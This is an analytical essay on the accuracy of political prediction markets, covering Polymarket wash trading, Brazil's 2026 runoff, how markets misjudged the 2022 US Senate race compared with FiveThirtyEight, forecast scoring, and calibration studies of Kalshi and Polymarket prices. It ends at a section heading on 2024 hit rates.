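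Researchers classified almost 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025 as likely wash trading, and 17% of the volume in election markets. Across all markets, the share reached nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and returned to about 20% that October. These figures are estimates, because no record shows for certain which trades were fake. Fortune (2025) notes that the researchers didn't suggest Polymarket itself was responsible.

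Wash trading can leave the price unchanged, because the same person can buy and sell at the current price. The greater danger is that it makes a market look better informed than it is. Readers may trust a price more because $100 million has been traded, even though $25 million of that could be fake. By default, Polymarket's home page also lists the contracts with the highest recent trading volume first, so wash traders can attract real buyers to a contract.

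### Brazil's election and the ban on trading

A market may work poorly when the people closest to an election can't easily trade. This became a question in Brazil's 2026 presidential election after President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government blocked Polymarket and Kalshi in April. Some Brazilians could still reach them through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

Polls before the first round on October 4 had Lula ahead of the right-wing senator Flávio Bolsonaro, but Bolsonaro finished about 2 points in front, and the two advanced to a runoff on October 25. The table shows how Bolsonaro's price changed, using figures from Petrov's *What Prediction Markets Say About Brazil's Runoff* (2026), Gulf Times' *Brazil's right embraces election betting odds amid growing polls scepticism* (2026), The Rio Times' *Brazil Bettors Back Flávio Bolsonaro at 83%* (2026) and Mendoza's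 *Bettors Back Lula at 91%, Expect Close Finish* (2026).

| Date | Bolsonaro's price | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 63¢ | Lula ahead in first-round polls |
| October 5 | 85¢ on Polymarket, 82¢ on Kalshi | Bolsonaro 2 points ahead in the first round |
| About October 17 | 77¢ | Bolsonaro about 2 points ahead in polls |
| October 24 | 83¢ | One poll tied, another with Bolsonaro 1 point ahead |
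| During the count | 9¢ | Lula ahead by 50.4% to 49.6% |

Lula won with 51.79% of the valid vote, according to EconoTimes' *FhantomBets Said Professional Traders Rated Lula's Runoff Chance at 30% to 40%* (2026).

The final polls alone didn't justify a price of about 80 cents. Suppose Bolsonaro led by 1 point and the standard error of the margin was 4 points. The formula for converting a margin into a probability then gives him a 60% chance. An 80% chance requires an expected lead of about 3.4 points, so traders would have needed to believe that the polls were underestimating him by more than 2 points. The first round gave them some reason to believe this, but Lula won by 3.6 points, so the polls had underestimated Lula.

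The Bloomberg columnist Jonathan Levin saw the ban as part of the problem, according to Zhang Yaqi's *1300亿美元财富一日蒸发* (2026), a Chinese-language article about the election. The ban shut out most Brazilians, so the remaining traders were largely foreigners, including American cryptocurrency enthusiasts. In September, Elon Musk, a longtime supporter of the Bolsonaro family, had shared a post about Bolsonaro's favourable odds. Zhang reports that Polymarket handled less than $32 million of trading between the two rounds, much of it around the first round and late on the day of the runoff.

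A Polymarket trader known as FhantomBets similarly blamed small bettors for pushing Lula's price down and said professionals had given him a 30% to 40% chance. Professionals with that view should have bought Lula contracts at about 20 cents, but caution would have limited how much they spent. A trader with logarithmic utility who believed Lula had a 35% chance would have staked only about 19% of their money at that price. FhantomBets also made the claim after Lula had won, when it was easy to say that experts had known better.

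It is hard to tell how much difference the ban made. Most of the rise in Bolsonaro's price had happened by the day after the first round, when traders everywhere had just learned that the polls had underestimated him. Brazil's currency and main share index also rose before the runoff, so the optimism wasn't confined to foreigners on prediction markets. Excluding locals also doesn't always make prices less accurate. In 2012, Americans had great difficulty using Betfair, but its price for Obama was closer to the result than Intrade's.

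Bolsonaro's odds influenced people outside the market. His supporters shared charts of them as if they were polls, some captioned with claims that Lula had lost. Levin argued that investors made a more serious mistake by using the odds to value Brazilian assets, and Zhang links the odds to about $130 billion of stock-market gains that disappeared after the result. Some of those gains probably came from the first-round vote rather than the odds. Zhang also suggests that confidence in victory may have led some Bolsonaro supporters to stay home, which would be the opposite of a bandwagon effect.

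Defenders of prediction markets reply that one upset proves little. *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (Irish Times, 2026) makes this argument, as do the betting experts cited in *Lula's upset not indicative of prediction market flaws, experts say* (Rybaltowski, 2026). An 80% favourite should lose one time in five, so the result counts only slightly against the market. A forecaster who had followed the tied poll and given each candidate a 50% chance would have rated Lula's win 2.5 times as likely as the market did. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally trustworthy should now put about 71% on the poll-based one.

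Americans could trade legally on their own midterms nine days later, but the traders were still not a representative sample of voters, as the Democratic strategist Steve Schale objects in *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* (Kennard, 2026). A market doesn't need a representative sample if enough well-informed people are free to correct its price, and the US market had more such people than the Brazilian one. The two markets were about the same size. Polymarket's contract on Brazil had about $249 million in reported volume and Kalshi's Senate contract had $114 million by October 30, but Polymarket counts both sides of each trade and Kalshi counts only one.

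## Why markets expected a Republican wave in 2022

Before the 2022 midterms, Democrats narrowly controlled both chambers of Congress. They had won the House 222–213 in 2020 and held half the seats in the Senate, where Vice President Kamala Harris broke ties. Republicans needed a net gain of five House seats and one Senate seat. By election day, traders on every major exchange thought Republicans would probably win both chambers. FiveThirtyEight agreed about the House but thought the Senate was closer to a toss-up.

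### Senate prices from April to election night

PredictIt's price for a Republican Senate reached 79% in April, fell to 35% in late August and recovered to 45% on September 26, according to AllSides' *Midterm elections* (2022). FiveThirtyEight's full forecast, which combined polls with fundamentals and expert ratings, gave Republicans a 53% chance of taking the Senate at its launch on June 30, according to Political Wire's *The Forecast Is More Or Less Back Where It Started* (2022). Their chance fell to 29% in mid-September and was back at 53% on November 1, according to The Hill's *FiveThirtyEight’s Senate forecast favors Republicans for first time since July* (2022).

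Traders began to favour the Republicans before FiveThirtyEight's full forecast did. *A Republican bubble?* (Pickles, 2022) reports that the Republicans' price passed 50% on Betfair on October 19. It did so on Smarkets the next day and on PredictIt and Polymarket slightly earlier, according to The Conversation (2022). The forecast switched to the Republicans 11 days after Smarkets did.

The table shows the Republicans' chance of winning the Senate. The October 17 figures are from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* (2022), and the last Polymarket figure is an estimate from a comparison by the blogger First Sigma, *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*

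| Date | Markets | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|
| September | PredictIt 45% (September 26) | 29% (mid-September) |
| October 17 | PredictIt 51%, Polymarket about 47% | 34% |
| Early November | Smarkets 65% | 54% (45% on polls alone) |
| November 7–8 | Polymarket about 66%, PredictIt 69–75%, Betfair 78% | 59% |

PredictIt's prices slightly overstated the chances its traders gave each party, because the prices added up to more than $1. In late October, a contract on Republican control of the Senate cost 69 cents and one on Democratic control cost 34 cents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Oddsmakers favor GOP in midterm elections* (2022). Dividing the Republican price by the $1.03 total lowers the party's implied chance from 69% to 67%.

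Betfair's price fell from 78% to 12% within a day as the votes came in. The Postrider's *Evaluating Our 2022 Senate Ratings* records that Democrats held every Senate seat they were defending and gained Pennsylvania, which gave them 51 seats after a runoff in Georgia. Republicans gained a net nine House seats and won the chamber 222–213.

Traders correctly favored Republicans to win the House. On the day before the election, PredictIt gave Republicans a 90% chance of winning it and FiveThirtyEight gave them 84%, according to investingLive's *What prediction markets are saying about Republicans' chances in the midterms* (2022). Their chances of winning the Senate were 69% on PredictIt and 59% at FiveThirtyEight. Together, these figures implied that the actual result, a Republican House and a Democratic Senate, had a chance of between 21% and 31% on PredictIt and between 25% and 41% at FiveThirtyEight.

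PredictIt's prices for individual races that day implied a 67% chance of a Republican win in Nevada, 60% in Pennsylvania, 50% in Arizona and 39% in New Hampshire. Democrats won all four. At those prices, the chance of a Democratic sweep would have been only 4% if the races were independent. But states tend to share polling errors, so the four results are closer to a single forecasting miss than to four separate ones.

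### The polling error the price implied

The formula for turning a margin into a probability also works in reverse. PredictIt's price on election day implied a 75% chance of a Republican Senate, which corresponds to an expected margin 0.67 standard errors better than the party needed. FiveThirtyEight's forecast of 59% corresponds to 0.23 standard errors, so the gap was about 0.45. This is equivalent to traders moving the forecast towards the Republicans by 1.8 points if the standard error was 4 points, or by 2.7 if it was 6. The calculation is approximate because control of the Senate depends on several races, not one margin.

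Traders could also have accepted FiveThirtyEight's expected margin and been more confident in it. But raising the probability from 59% to 75% that way would require a standard error of about 1.3 points instead of 4. After the polling errors of 2016 and 2020, few people had reason to trust polls that much. Traders more likely believed that the forecast was too favourable to Democrats.

The implied correction was about the same three weeks earlier. On October 17, PredictIt's 51% and FiveThirtyEight's 34% were 0.44 standard errors apart. PredictIt's price and FiveThirtyEight's forecast then rose by similar amounts.

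In early November, FiveThirtyEight's polls-only forecast gave Republicans a 45% chance, while Smarkets' price implied 65%, a difference equivalent to about 2 points of margin. The fundamentals and expert ratings in FiveThirtyEight's full forecast accounted for 0.9 points of that difference, and traders added the other 1.1.

### Why traders distrusted the polls

Astral Codex Ten reported that polls had overestimated Joe Biden's support by an average of four points in 2020, and linked the high market prices to the possibility of a similar error. A correction of 1.8 points meant expecting 45% of that error to recur.

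Observers also had reasons to expect polling errors in particular states. Outside the Beltway's *The Polls Are Essentially Meaningless But They’re Here to Stay* (2022) quotes a colleague of the New York Times analyst Nate Cohn, who warned that part of the Democrats' strength in Senate polls came from states where polls had exaggerated their support two years earlier, including Wisconsin, North Carolina and Ohio. Cohn had published a similar warning. The commentator Richard Hanania (2022) cites a Vox analysis of 48 competitive Senate races from 2014 to 2020, in which polls had underestimated the Republican in 40. In Indiana in 2018, the last five polls put the Democrat ahead by an average of 1.3 points, but the Republican won by 5.9.

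The Economist calculated that Democrats had about a four-in-five chance of keeping the Senate based on the polls alone, but only a one-in-two chance if the polling errors of the previous election recurred. Their expected number of seats would then fall from 52 to 50, according to Political Wire's *Do You Believe the Polls?* (2022). PredictIt's 45% for the Republicans later that month was much closer to the second scenario.

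Prices more favourable to Republicans than the polls had also helped markets in 2018 and 2020, particularly in states where polls kept missing Republican voters, according to Arpit Gupta's *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election* (2022). Gupta gives three possible reasons: traders might have had good information about which voters the polls were missing, assumed that the last error would recur, or simply favoured Republicans and been lucky.

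The 2018 and 2020 results do not distinguish between these explanations, because under all three, prices would be more favourable to Republicans than the polls in years when the polls overestimated Democrats. In 2022 the polls did not have the same error, but prices still favoured Republicans more than the polls did. This is some evidence against the idea that traders could tell how large the polling error would be.

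Betting with the markets' Republican lean had not always been profitable. In the comments on the statistician Andrew Gelman's *How good are election prediction markets?*, Rajiv Sethi says that markets beat the Economist's model several months before the 2020 election but did worse than it near the end. Someone who bet according to the model would have made 16%, but would have lost 7% if Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin had gone the other way. In the Georgia runoffs of January 2021, both Republican favourites lost, as Tully (2021) describes in *Betting odds heavily favored Georgia’s GOP candidates, then suddenly collapsed*.

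### Can past errors predict the next one?

Nate Silver, then at FiveThirtyEight, argued that past polling errors can't reliably predict the direction of future ones. He compared a pollster to a golfer who keeps hitting the ball to the left, and who will adjust and may even start hitting it too far to the right. He found that polls since 1998 had overstated Democrats by an average of only 0.7 points in Senate races and 1.2 in House races.

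Hanania replied that this average depends on the starting year. From 2014 to 2020, the lean towards Democrats was statistically significant for presidential, governor, Senate and House elections alike. But those years include just four election cycles, and Hanania admitted feeling "embarrassed" about calling the results significant.

Hanania is more convincing on why pollsters might fail to adjust. If they reach too few voters without degrees, they can give more weight to those they do reach, but that doesn't help if the Republicans who answer polls vote differently from those who don't. Joshua Clinton and two colleagues studied telephone polling in 12 competitive states in 2020 and found that Republicans were 3.2 points less likely than Democrats to cooperate. Correcting for this made the polls accurate in Colorado, but not in Wisconsin, Pennsylvania or four other states. In Michigan, callers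 tried 159,829 people and got 1,232 responses.

How much a trader should correct the polls depends on how much of the bias lasts from one election to the next. Suppose the polls overstated Democrats by an average of 4 points in two elections, and that random error in each election has a standard deviation of 3 points. Before seeing those results, the trader thought the lasting bias was equally likely to favour either party, with a standard deviation of *b*. The best estimate of the lasting bias is then

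4 × 2*b*² / (2*b*² + 9)

If *b* is 1 point, the estimate is 0.7 points. If *b* is 2 points, the estimate is 1.9 points, close to the correction implied by the 75% price. The price was therefore defensible for someone who thought large, lasting biases were common, but too high for someone who thought most polling error was random. Two elections are too few to settle which view is right, and using only 2016 and 2020 leaves out 2012, when polls underestimated Democrats.

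The day before the vote, Nate Silver saw arguments that the polls could be wrong in either direction, as quoted in Political Wire's *Will the Polls Be Wrong Again?* (2022). As polling gets harder, forecasters might reasonably rely more on fundamentals, which were bad for Democrats, with Biden's approval at 42% and inflation at 8.2%. But pollsters who had overstated Democrats twice would be more embarrassed to do it again than to understate them, which could influence their methods.

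FiveThirtyEight later rated the polls of 2021–22 the most accurate it had measured, tied with those of 2004, according to Mediaite's *‘Congrats to the Pollsters!’* But Nieman Lab points out that the polling averages on RealClearPolitics missed the margin by more than 4 points in six prominent Senate races, including Arizona and Pennsylvania. Traders had feared that polls would underestimate Republicans, but in those two states they underestimated the Democrats, who won by about 5 points.

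One possible reason is that the earlier errors came from voters drawn in by Donald Trump, who wasn't on the ballot in 2022. Gupta favours this explanation. But polls had also underestimated Republicans in several Midwestern states in 2018, when Trump wasn't on the ballot either.

### A contest that asked about the polls directly

A forecasting contest run by the Salem Center at the University of Texas and the research group CSPI provides more direct evidence of traders' reasons than election prices alone, because it included a question on whether FiveThirtyEight would prove biased. Contestants traded with play money and could win a fellowship. Hanania, who designed the questions, published the prices in September and again in a later article (2022).

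| Question | September 26 | October 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Will Republicans win the Senate? | 47% | 60% |
| Will FiveThirtyEight's full forecast favour them on election day? | 22% | 59% |
| Will it overstate Democrats by an average of at least 3 points in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin? | 47% | 55% |

In September, contestants thought Republicans were much more likely to win the Senate than to be favoured by FiveThirtyEight's forecast. The gap between the two prices implies at least a 25% chance that Republicans would win after the forecast had favoured Democrats.

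The doubt is even clearer in the question about the three states. If the forecast were unbiased and its average error in those states had a standard deviation of 4 points, it would overstate Democrats by 3 points or more only 23% of the time. With that standard deviation, a price of 47% implies that contestants expected the forecast to overstate Democrats by 2.7 points, and a price of 55% implies 3.5 points.

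These were states where polls had done badly before, so contestants may have expected a smaller error elsewhere. That could help explain why the prices for the Senate and for FiveThirtyEight's final forecast were almost equal by October 31. Hanania found the match hard to reconcile with the expected polling error and thought it was probably temporary. By the eve of the election, the contest gave Republicans a 74% chance of taking the Senate, higher than the chance on any other platform First Sigma examined.

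The contest's participants distrusted the polls, but they weren't necessarily typical of people betting money. In September the contest's prices were very close to PredictIt's, which Hanania first took as a sign that both were near the truth. In October, after seeing that forecasts on Metaculus, a site where people don't bet money, were much closer to the polls, Hanania began to suspect that the gaps mostly reflected the politics of each site's users.

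### Republican polls and talk of a wave

Many of the late polls came from Republican-leaning firms. The Trafalgar Group alone published 48 polls of congressional races, according to Popular Information's *Political media is broken*. Its reputation had grown because its 2016 and 2020 polls showed Trump doing better than other pollsters' did.

*‘Red wave’ washout*, a New York Times investigation (Rutenberg, Bensinger and Eder, 2022), describes how Republican-leaning polls made the Senate race in Washington state look close. In midsummer, polls had Democratic senator Patty Murray ahead by as much as 20 points. Trafalgar then put her lead at 2 points, and other Republican-leaning polls showed a similarly close race. Murray won by nearly 15. In New Hampshire, nonpartisan polls gave Democratic senator Maggie Hassan a lead of 8 to 10 points, while Trafalgar and InsiderAdvantage had the race about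 even. Hassan won by 9.

These polls probably raised market prices, but they can explain only part of the gap with FiveThirtyEight, because its forecast also included many of them. Traders who relied on RealClearPolitics would have seen a more Republican projection, with 53 Republican senators. Gupta found that RealClearPolitics' averages were further from the results than FiveThirtyEight's forecast margins. Sean Trende, the site's senior elections analyst, rejects the claim that partisan polls caused the error.

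Some of the Republicans' autumn gains were also real. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School Poll, found that their support rose in polls from across the industry. New York Times/Siena polls moved from a 1-point Democratic lead in September to a 3-point Republican lead in mid-October, and Republicans won the national House vote by 3 points. Traders who expected the Democrats' summer lead to disappear were right, but they were wrong to expect the national swing to win Republicans the decisive Senate races.

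Journalists and commentators also predicted a Republican victory. Broadcasters and podcasters used the phrase "red tsunami" nearly 4,000 times in October, more than ten times as often as in September. Some campaign officials didn't believe their private polls, which showed close races. Split Ticket's *A Final Note* (2022) warned on election day that party insiders' confidence contradicted the polls, and that insiders had been wrong more often than right.

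Gelman thinks bettors may have followed this conventional wisdom, which made more sense earlier in the year than after the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Pickles goes further and describes a bubble. Political bettors have a saying, "bet the trend, not the poll", and many kept projecting the Republicans' gains after the polls had levelled off. Matthew Shaddick, head of politics at Smarkets, called the last month "one-way traffic". Betfair's peak of 78% fits this account, but PredictIt's price fits it less well, because its gap with FiveThirtyEight's forecast hardly changed from mid-October to election day.

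The clearest sign that markets overreacted came from Pennsylvania. During the televised debate between the Republican Mehmet Oz and the Democrat John Fetterman, who was recovering from a stroke, Oz's implied chance of winning rose from 52% to 65% in betting markets. FiveThirtyEight still had Fetterman narrowly ahead a week later. Fetterman won by nearly 5 points, and Sethi called the reaction to the debate on social media and in the markets "absurd".

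Professional analysts made a similar mistake. The Center for Politics predicted a net Republican gain of 24 House seats and a narrow Republican Senate majority. In its review, *How we assessed 2022 the way we did* (2022), the Center says it struggled to believe polls that were good for Democrats because some of the same pollsters had overstated Democratic support before. It also gave too little weight to the special elections after the abortion ruling, in which Democrats had done unusually well. These analysts weren't trading contracts, so the error can't have come only from how prediction markets work.

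Not every forecaster expected a wave. The Economist's model had a toss-up Senate and a small Republican win in the House as the most likely result, according to G. Elliott Morris (2022). The day before the election, Morris had published an article predicting a "ripple" instead.

### Republican bettors and stake caps

PredictIt's users may also have been more Republican than the public. First Sigma suggests that many Democrats lost money on Hillary Clinton in 2016 and left the site, while Trump supporters won and had more to bet. The economist David Rothschild told Gelman that right-wing users dominated the site's comment section, although people who comment may differ from those who trade.

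PredictIt's prices after the 2020 election are stronger evidence of partisan betting. In late November, weeks after news organizations declared Biden the winner, a contract on Trump winning by at least 280 electoral votes cost as much as 9 cents. Jeremiah Johnson notes in *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* that Trump was challenging the results in too few states to win by that much, even if every challenge succeeded. Johnson thinks these buyers were expressing loyalty.

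The contest and Manifold, a play-money market, used essentially the same trading system, but on the eve of the 2022 election the contest gave Republicans a 74% chance of winning the Senate and Manifold gave them 58%. First Sigma attributes most of that gap to differences between their users.

A fixed Republican bias can't fully explain traders' expectations, because through late summer PredictIt's traders had favoured Democrats to keep the Senate. Partisanship and distrust of polls are also hard to separate, since a Republican may find it easier to believe that polls undercount Republicans and may also have good evidence for it. Hanania, who hoped Republicans would win, had bought 2,000 Oz contracts on PredictIt at an average of 34 cents and kept them when the price reached 65 cents, citing both past polling errors and a gut feeling about the candidates.

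That purchase cost $680, close to PredictIt's $850 limit. Rothschild argues that the limit made the price closer to the average trader's opinion, because a confident trader with a lot of money couldn't correct it. This may help explain why PredictIt's price was about 5 points higher than Polymarket's, but not why Betfair, which had no such cap, reached 78%.

The evidence best supports distrust of the polls as the main reason for the gap. This explanation accounts for the contest's prices and the similar errors by professional analysts, and it applies to exchanges with different rules and users. Partisanship and stake caps probably made PredictIt's price somewhat less accurate. Partisan polls and talk of a wave made the expected polling error seem more plausible, and may have caused the final rise on Betfair.

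### How the forecasts scored

First Sigma compared forecasts on ten questions, all made the day before the election. It used a log score, rescaled so that a perfect forecast earned 10 points and forecasting 50% on every question earned zero. Metaculus came first, followed by FiveThirtyEight, Manifold, Polymarket and PredictIt, and the Salem Center contest came last.

The table shows the report's usual Brier and log scores for the Senate question alone. Lower scores are better. The Polymarket and PredictIt probabilities are calculated from First Sigma's comparison.

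| Forecaster | Republican Senate | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 46% | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Manifold | 58% | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 59% | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Polymarket | 66% | 0.44 | 1.08 |
| PredictIt | 71% | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Salem Center contest | 74% | 0.55 | 1.35 |

Gupta calculated Brier scores for control of the Senate and eight Senate races. Metaculus was again clearly best, Manifold was slightly ahead of FiveThirtyEight, and PredictIt was last. The comparison didn't include Polymarket. PredictIt also scored worse than FiveThirtyEight when Gupta used prices from two days or a week before the election.

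The two rankings cover many of the same races, so they don't independently confirm each other. Small differences in method also change the order. FiveThirtyEight published a third version of its forecast that used polls and fundamentals but not expert ratings, and Johnson notes that this version would have beaten Metaculus in First Sigma's comparison. After the election, FiveThirtyEight found that its full version had mistakenly used old expert ratings, which probably lowered its score.

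Manifold's good result owed a lot to First Sigma, one of its biggest traders. First Sigma considered FiveThirtyEight's forecast more reliable than the real-money markets, and so made by far the largest bet on a Democratic Senate, which moved Manifold's price towards the forecast. Manifold's score is therefore weak evidence about whether play money works better than real money.

Metaculus's advantage may have come from giving more weight to forecasters with good track records. Its weighted forecast gave Republicans a 46% chance of winning the Senate, while the median of its users' recent forecasts was 60%. But the weighted forecast did worse than FiveThirtyEight on Nevada and Georgia.

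First Sigma also estimated how much the Senate result should change a reader's trust in each forecaster. A reader who initially trusted them all equally would multiply their trust in each one by the probability it gave to a Democratic win, divided by the average probability across the forecasters. This raises trust in Metaculus by 39%, Manifold by 8% and FiveThirtyEight by 7%, and lowers trust in Polymarket by 13% and PredictIt by 24%. First Sigma roughly estimates that it would take 10 to 50 similar results for the differences to become statistically significant, which is 20 to 100 years at one national election every two years.

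Johnson is harsher, arguing that traders "added negative value" by departing from FiveThirtyEight's public forecast when they could have copied it. This is true of the 2022 Senate forecast. But to show that traders should always copy the model, Johnson would need to count the years when departing from it helped, and Gupta thinks 2018 and 2020 were two of them.

### What supporters of markets conceded

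The columnist John Stossel, who had promoted prediction markets as the best guide to elections, admitted in Reason's *The Election Betting Markets Fell Short. They're Still the Most Flexible Predictor* (2022) that the markets "didn't do so well". He accepted that statistical modellers had done better on the Senate, but defended the markets' long-term record and speed. At 8:23 p.m. on election night, with 12% of New Hampshire's vote counted, traders gave Hassan more than a 90% chance of winning, up from 63% earlier that day. The Associated Press called the race at 11:39 p.m.

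Rothschild also praised how quickly markets had absorbed the results. That speed is useful on election night, but reacting to results is different from forecasting them before votes are counted. Prices had to move so far partly because they had been wrong before the count began.

Sethi thought that, apart from Pennsylvania, the markets hadn't done badly and that "the roll of the dice made them look bad this cycle". Bad luck is a reasonable explanation when the price was 66% or 71%, since favourites at those prices often lose. It would be less convincing if traders made the same kind of error in election after election.

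Hanania, who had given Republicans a 65% chance of winning the Senate, wrote three days after the vote in *Election Takes and Links, 11/11/22* (2022) that "polls can be trusted after all". Hanania said that Republican-leaning pollsters had mostly been lucky in 2016 and 2020, and that FiveThirtyEight's averaging of the available polls had had "a very good night". That conclusion is also based on a single election. Before the 2022 vote, Silver had said that at least two more cycles of errors in the same direction would be needed to show that the polls had a systematic bias.

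## How often contracts come true at the prices they carry

One election provides too little data to test calibration, so researchers pool thousands of contracts. They can group the contracts by price and count how many paid out, but the groups become small once researchers also separate politics from sport, or prices a month before the event from prices on the last day. A regression uses all the prices at once and summarizes their relationship to outcomes with two numbers.

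### Fitting a calibration curve

The usual regression is

logit(*P*) = *a* + *b* × logit(price)

where *P* is the chance that the contract pays and logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), the logarithm of the odds. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1, so its logit is 0.85. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, *P* equals the price at every level and the market is well calibrated.

When *a* is 0, the formula raises the odds to the power *b*. If *b* is 1.83, a 70-cent contract's odds of 2.33 to 1 become 4.71 to 1, or about an 82.5% chance of paying. A 20-cent contract's odds of 0.25 to 1 become 0.079 to 1, or a chance of about 7%. A 50-cent contract stays at 50%. A slope *b* above 1 therefore means that prices are compressed, or too close to 50 cents, while a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

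The other number, *a*, measures whether Yes contracts generally pay more or less often than their prices imply. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi traders buy too much Yes in markets that mostly settle as No. In their data, contracts about a single person or company that traded at around 46 cents paid only 21% of the time, according to InGame. If *a* were 0, the slope *b* would have to be above 8 to produce that result. With *b* at 1, an *a* of −1.17 is enough, and the same *a* would give a 70-cent contract only a 42% chance. Correcting the slope alone would instead raise that contract's chance above 70%.

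Control contracts should show much less of this bias, because if traders overpaid for Yes on both parties, others could profit by buying No on both.

### Political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) fitted this regression to 292 million trades on 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025, excluding trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents. Sports prices on Kalshi were close to calibrated in the last two days, and weather prices were too extreme. Political prices were the most compressed, with an average slope of 1.64 on Kalshi and 1.31 on Polymarket. The table shows the political slopes and what each implies for a 70-cent contract if *a* is 0.

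| Time until trading closed | Kalshi slope | 70¢ on Kalshi | Polymarket slope | 70¢ on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–24 hours | 1.48 | 78% | 1.28 | 75% |
| 24–48 hours | 1.52 | 78% | 1.23 | 74% |
| 2 days to 1 week | 1.83 | 83% | 1.98 | 84% |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.83 | 83% | 1.68 | 81% |
| More than 1 month | 1.73 | 81% | 1.09 | 72% |

Kalshi's slopes are high in every row, but Polymarket's prices were nearly calibrated more than a month ahead. If favourites were underpriced mainly because traders forgo interest on the money they tie up, Polymarket's slope should have been highest that far ahead.

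The right row of the table for a control contract depends on when trading stops, because Le measured the time to that point rather than to the vote. Kalshi's control contracts depend on who leads each chamber on February 1, so if trading stays open until then, even a price from election eve belongs in the last row.

Each slope also averages contracts that behaved differently. On Kalshi, slopes for contracts on the Electoral College ranged from 1.53 to 2.87, depending on the time left before closing, while those for contracts on the Trump administration's actions ranged from 0.54 to 1.64. The overall slope for political contracts fell to 0.93 between one and three hours before closing, but Le attributes this to the mix of contracts, since Trump administration contracts made up 63% of the trades in that period.

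How Le weighted the trades matters even more. In the table, a trade of 1,000 contracts counts 1,000 times as much as a trade of one. Counting every trade equally lowers Kalshi's slope for two days to a week from 1.83 to 1.29. The implied chance that a 70-cent contract pays out then falls from 83% to 75%.

This helps to explain why other researchers found much less compression. Bürgi and colleagues, who took at most one price per contract per day, estimated that a 70-cent Kalshi contract was worth 70.6 cents, and found no clear bias in politics. A presidential contract with a million trades strongly affects Le's slopes but has very little effect on theirs.

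Le also reports that a model based on subject, time remaining and trade size explains 87.3% of the variation in calibration across 216 estimated slopes. The model has 72 parameters. The 87.3% is not the share of results the model can predict, and it doesn't show that the model would fit slopes from another year equally well.

Studies that combine all subjects tend to be more reassuring. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes research on about a million contracts and questions from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, which found forecasts "overall highly calibrated". *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports on a study of 2.24 million Kalshi markets, which found that prices behaved more like probabilities as events approached. Neither result contradicts Le's, because an overall average is a poor guide to politics,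 which accounted for less than 8% of the Kalshi trades in Le's data, while sport accounted for two-thirds. The million-question study also found systematic errors in some important subjects.

Decker argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026) that good calibration doesn't make prices informative. Poorly calibrated prices can still be useful, because compressed prices can rank races perfectly from least to most likely, and a reader who knew the true slope could recover the probabilities.

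### Do large bets compress the price?

Le found that on Kalshi, political trades of a single contract had a slope of 1.19, compared with 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. When the gap was measured within each time period, it averaged 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.75). On Polymarket, which had nine times as many political trades, the gap was 0.11 (−0.15 to 0.39). Le suggests that Polymarket has enough trading to absorb large bets, and that big bettors there split their money among several wallets.

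Le attributes the Kalshi result to confident partisans on opposite sides, whose large bets cancel out and keep the price near 50 cents. Le can't test this explanation because the data doesn't identify traders. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymized Kalshi account records from the month before the 2024 election. Accounts with more than 100 trades made up 93% of the volume, and the party they bet on was unrelated to how their home areas had voted. About four-fifths of these accounts' volume came from traders who took both sides of a contract.

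People who traded only once looked more partisan, with 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. This counts against Le's explanation, although a postal code is a rough indicator of a person's politics, and frequent traders don't necessarily place the largest orders.

The gap must arise because large trades were in different contracts from small ones, or were made at different times. If one person buys a single contract and another buys 1,000 of the same contract at the same moment, they pay nearly the same price and the same result settles both trades. If most large trades were in a few presidential contracts at 60 cents, all of which paid out, while small trades were spread across many minor questions, large trades would have a higher slope even if their size had no effect on prices. Le's suggestion that limits on positions would make political prices more accurate needs stronger evidence than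 this gap.

### Kalshi and the Iowa markets

Gruca and Rietz found a much larger bias on Kalshi. In their July 2026 working paper, contracts priced at a 20% chance of winning won less than 1.5% of the time, The Highland County Press reports. In 44 election markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, prices were close to how often contracts actually won, regardless of the market's size or activity. Gruca cautions that he can't say how Kalshi's prices have behaved since the paper's data collection ended.

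The Kalshi figure is far from other estimates. Le's slope of 1.83 gives a 20-cent contract a 7% chance, and Bürgi and colleagues' line gives it about 19%. If the true chance were 1.5%, buying No at 80 cents would earn an average of 23% before fees. Traders could have overlooked this for a while, but a sample with few upsets is a more likely explanation than a permanent bias this large.

A low count of underdog wins can be overwhelming evidence of mispricing or almost no evidence, depending on how closely the races are correlated. Suppose a sample has 70 races, each with an underdog priced at 20 cents, and only one underdog wins. If the races were independent and the prices were right, about 14 underdogs should have won, and the chance of one or none winning would be about three in a million. But if all the underdogs belonged to one party and a single national swing decided every race, correct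 prices would imply an 80% chance that none of them won.

Gruca attributes the difference between the exchanges to momentum. In *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control*, Gruca and Rietz (2026) tested for it by examining whether earlier price changes on Kalshi and Iowa helped predict later ones in 2026. Iowa's prices showed no significant momentum or reversal, while Kalshi's sometimes showed momentum. Neither exchange consistently led the other from day to day. This is some evidence that traders on one exchange were not copying prices on the other, although daily prices would not reveal copying that happened within hours.

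Prices can show momentum because traders chase a rising price, which makes prices too extreme, or because they react slowly to news, which leaves prices too close to 50 cents. For example, news that should raise a contract from 60 cents to 80 may raise it by only 5 cents a day for four days, so anyone who buys at 65, 70 or 75 cents gets a contract with an 80% chance of paying out. Slow reactions therefore fit the overpriced 20-cent contracts better than Gruca's account of traders chasing a rising price does.

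### Hit rates in 2024

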